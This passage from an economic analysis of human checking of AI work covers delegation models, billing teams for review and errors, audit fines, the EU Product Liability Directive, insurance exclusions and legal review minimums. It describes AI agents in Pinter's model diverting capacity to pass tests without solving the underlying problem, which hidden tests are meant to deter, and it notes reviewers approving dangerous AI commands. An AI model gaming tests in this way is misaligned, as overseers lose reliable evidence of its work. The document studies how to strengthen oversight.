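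In the paper's illustrative settings, a correct result gains the worker 8 units and the employer 14, while a wrong one loses them 6 and 12. Each unit of the worker's effort also lowers the employer's payoff by 0.3. The worker gets 75 percent of tasks right and the AI 65 percent. A worker who spends 2.5 units of effort on a task by hand gets an average payoff of 2.0, compared with 3.1 for using the AI without checking. The worker therefore gives the task to the AI, and the employer's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9. This worker is poor at finding the AI's errors, so checking isn't worth the effort. A colleague who could find errors with a fifth of the effort would also use the AI but would check its work, and the employer would get 7.3.

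The worker in the model isn't lazy and knows how often the AI is wrong, but still makes a choice that hurts the employer. Because the worker either does the whole task by hand or delegates it entirely, an improvement in the AI can change the worker's behavior suddenly and leave the employer worse off. For example, a fast worker who spends only 1 unit of effort on the task and is bad at finding errors will work by hand when the AI is right 65 percent of the time, and the employer gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the worker switches to using it unchecked, and the employer gets 6.2.

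Little data supports the model. The paper shows how to estimate the model's quantities from the records of one clinician who examined 38 cases with and without an AI's output. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts on 15 cases instead of 17. That fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

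Employers could try to bring the two choices together by giving workers a bigger reward for correct results, but in the model a fixed bonus helps with only some workers. Paying directly for visible checking works better. It widens the range of workers who check and narrows the range whose use of AI harms the employer, though it has less effect on people who are bad at checking. The first worker above gains at most 0.56 from a unit of checking that costs 1, so the payment in the paper's example, 0.2 per unit, wouldn't change what that worker does. The employer also has to be able to see the effort, and a log showing that a file was open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anybody read it.

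### Whether owners buy too little verification

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that firms do not necessarily spend too little on verification. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners never wanted, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hurts everyone. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes diversion less rewarding.

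An owner who verifies more also lowers the risk of the common loss for all the other firms and gets no credit for it, which suggests that owners verify too little. But when every firm verifies more, useful production grows and competition for workers raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit of verifying. Individual owners ignore this effect and so overestimate that benefit. The wage effect alone would lead owners to buy slightly too much verification, so whether they buy too much or too little overall depends on which effect is larger.

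Pinter concludes more firmly that if all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, agents would divert less and the common risk would fall, while useful output stayed about the same. People would be better off even when adding verification alone would not help.

These results hold for small changes in a simplified economy with one sector and a fixed number of workers, and nobody has estimated the model from data on real firms. Verification in the model also changes what agents try to do, while a reviewer of claim denials catches errors that already exist. The wage effect is a weak reason to think the invented firm checks its denials enough, since claimants bear four-fifths of the loss that review would prevent. It is a better reason to doubt that requiring more verification always helps.

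### Charging teams for minutes and errors

An organization can correct the split between its departments by billing each team for reviewer minutes at their true price and for the full loss from the errors that review misses. With ten reviewers, the invented firm's price is $1.98 a minute. The code team would pay about $6,270 a day for 53 minutes of review per change and $1,790 for the errors review missed. Ten minutes more or less per change would raise its total bill, so the team would choose the firm's best plan without a manager imposing it.

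Teams should pay for both review time and errors. If they paid only for review time, they would ask for no review, and if they paid only for errors, they would ask for as much review as they could get. The price per minute also has to reflect the shortage of reviewers, because at $1 a minute the teams would together ask for more review than ten people can do.

A team can be billed only for errors that somebody finds. Under the ten-reviewer plan, about one wrongful denial gets past review every six working days. If only one in ten of these is ever found, the team has to be charged $50,000 for each one found, instead of $5,000, to make the average charge right. It would get such a bill about once every three months. A manager who had gone a whole quarter without one might decide that review was a waste of money. The team would also have a strong reason to hide its mistakes, so people outside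 the team should do the audits.

Internal charging also doesn't help outsiders unless the firm chooses to include their losses. For claim denials to get 27 minutes of review, the firm has to bill the team for the claimant's $4,000 loss, even though the firm doesn't bear that loss itself.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a contract of this general kind for software repairs, with language models playing both the coding agents and the employees who supervised them. An employee earns a share of the value of correct work and risks a fine for approving faulty work. The simulation applied this contract and an ordinary one to the same finished repairs.

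| Per week | Ordinary contract | Bonus and fine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs delivered | 38.3 | 19.4 |
| Faulty repairs delivered | 61.3 | 2.9 |
| Firm's profit or loss | −$14,746 | $275 |

Faulty deliveries fell by 95 percent, but employees also held back about half of the correct repairs. They couldn't reliably tell which repairs worked, so withholding doubtful ones was the safe choice. The equivalent in a real office would be a claims team that stops sending decisions to avoid being billed for a wrong one.

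The size of the effect is uncertain. Xu and colleagues chose values for the quality of the signal and the worth of each repair, and they assumed that employees would withhold work whenever the expected fine exceeded the bonus. The estimated range for the firm's profit includes losses. When they instead told the simulated employees about fines of different sizes, larger fines did not steadily reduce faulty work. A firm that wants to charge for errors should first give its teams good tests and sources to check against, or it will lose work because teams become cautious.

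### Fines and the odds of an audit

For losses that fall on outsiders, a regulator can charge the firm. The same paper gives a rule for how much:

audit probability × fine = outside damage

A firm that faces fines will choose the amount of checking that minimizes its checking costs plus expected fines. The best amount for society minimizes checking costs plus expected damage, so the firm will choose it if the expected fine for an error equals the damage. A regulator that audits 5 percent of the invented firm's denials would have to charge $80,000 for each wrongful denial it finds to make the expected fine equal the $4,000 of outside damage. The firm would then count the full $5,000 and go back to 27 minutes of checking.

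The probability used to set the fine has to include the chance that the auditor recognizes the error. When an error does $20,000 of damage to outsiders and the regulator audits 5 percent of items, the fine has to be $400,000 if auditors recognize every error they examine, and $500,000 if they recognize only four out of five.

The rule assumes that the regulator can collect the fine and that whoever faces it cares only about its average cost. Neither is likely when the fine is $400,000 per error. Xu and colleagues put the fine on the employee who approved the work, but very few employees could pay that much, and most would refuse to approve anything at that risk. A small company might not be able to pay either.

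Suppose a company makes 60 code changes a day like the invented firm's, and outsiders bear the whole $20,000 loss from each faulty one. The company could pay a fine of at most $100,000, and the regulator audits 3 changes a day, or 5 percent. The expected fine for a faulty change is then $5,000, a quarter of the damage. The company would review each change for 42 minutes instead of the 63 it would spend if it bore the full loss, and four times as many errors would escape. If the regulator audited 12 changes a day, or 20 percent, the expected fine would equal the damage. The extra review would be worth about $1,450 a day after its own cost, so the nine extra audits are justified only if each costs less than about $160. Thorough audits of complicated code could easily cost more.

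### Product liability for software

A lawsuit works much like a fine, with the injured person in the auditor's role. The audit probability becomes the chance that the injured person notices the error, sues and wins.

The European Union is about to raise that chance for software. A directive that EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026 treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The directive also makes defects easier to prove (Council of the EU, 2024). A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions, so records of testing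 and review will be useful in court.

The directive leaves out much of the harm an AI system can cause. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The directive covers a faulty update that wipes a family's photographs, but not a wrongful refusal that costs someone $4,000 and does no other harm.

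The directive also applies mostly to suppliers. A company that only uses an AI tool it bought is not liable under it, but a company that builds its own tool, or substantially modifies a bought one before putting it into service, can be. The directive therefore gives suppliers a reason to test their software, but gives a claims office little reason to spend more time reviewing what the software writes. National negligence and contract rules still apply to the office.

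The revised EU Product Liability Directive will take effect gradually and unevenly. It applies to products that come onto the market after December 8, though it may also cover an older product after a substantial modification or update, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, and twelve other countries had drafts (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) calls the new rules more relevant than the AI Act for small firms that build software.

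US courts are working out the question under state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the app's design to go ahead, without deciding whether the app was defective. Like the EU directive, the ruling concerned a software maker's liability for a death, not the money people lose when an office fails to check its AI's work.

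### What insurers exclude

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to check. If a policy paid four-fifths of the firm's losses from errors and the premium didn't depend on how much the firm checked, the firm would again act as though each error cost a fifth as much. Charging careful firms less would restore some of the incentive.

Insurers have lately been moving to stop covering AI. Exclusions are spreading through American general liability policies and through the professional policies that cover mistakes in a firm's services (Lucas (2026), *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). New data showed 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, with no replacement cover from insurers that operate under full state approval (Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The market remains split, without a clear standard for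 what to cover, and many policies don't mention AI, which invites disputes over claims (Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

When an insurer excludes AI errors from a policy, the firm bears the loss, so in theory it should check more, provided it knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, and Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that many have lost cover anyway. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, which gives Kenneally a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible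 because few managers reread a renewed policy. An exclusion also leaves victims worse off when the firm can't pay. Insurers could do more good by basing premiums on checks they can verify, such as the share of planted errors a firm's reviewers catch.

### Should the law set a minimum?

A legal minimum avoids the pricing problem by requiring a certain amount of review regardless of the organization's incentives. The legal tiers described earlier do this for some decisions.

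The main argument against minimums is the reviewer time they require, which is enormous if a rule ignores stakes. Spending five minutes on every item would take nearly three times the hours available to the invented firm's ten reviewers, and most of that time would go to meeting summaries. Minimums also delay work.

Minimums also encourage box-ticking, because an inspector can count signatures and minutes more easily than attention. A firm that would rather not check can have people open each file, wait and approve it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and each of those approvals would have satisfied a rule requiring human sign-off. In Pinter's model, forcing firms to verify more, without any cut in AI capacity, may not make people better off.

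Limiting a minimum review time to high-stakes decisions avoids most of the expense. Suppose the law required 20 minutes for each claim denial. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss from errors, and counts only that share, would have to spend nine minutes more on each denial than it wanted to. That would cost the firm about $360 a day and prevent about $1,190 in losses, with nearly all of the gain going to claimants. But the $360 would prevent no losses if reviewers didn't use the extra time to check the claims.

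Defenders of minimums can also reply that charges, fines, lawsuits and premiums all depend on someone noticing the harm, tracing it to the error and collecting the money. This often fails when harm is slow. The latest Robodebt compensation came about ten years after the letters began, and a manager judged on this year's budget has little reason to worry about a payment ten years away. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the EU directive also sets a final deadline for claims over injuries that take a long time to appear.

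It also fails when harm is spread thinly. If the invented firm stopped reviewing refund replies because customers bore four-fifths of the loss, 20 customers a day would each lose $240. Few would sue over that amount, but their losses would total $1.2 million over 250 working days. It fails again when a single error could cost more than the firm owns and no insurer will cover it, because the firm's loss stops at bankruptcy, however large the damage. A minimum works in all three cases because an inspector can enforce it before anyone is hurt.

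This reply is convincing for slow, scattered or ruinous harm, but it doesn't justify a minimum for losses that fall mostly on the firm, such as an outage of its own website. The firm already has a strong reason to prevent those, and it knows its error rates and search times better than a legislator does.

Where a minimum is justified, the law could require a detection rate instead of a number of minutes. Twenty minutes of honest searching would find about 86 percent of the errors in the firm's claim denials. A regulator could require reviewers to catch that share of planted errors, which someone who just waits out the time and clicks through would fail to do. Such a rule would also let reviewers save time with better tools. If those tools cut the average search time from ten minutes to five, reviewers could meet the standard in ten minutes, while a time minimum would still hold them to 20.
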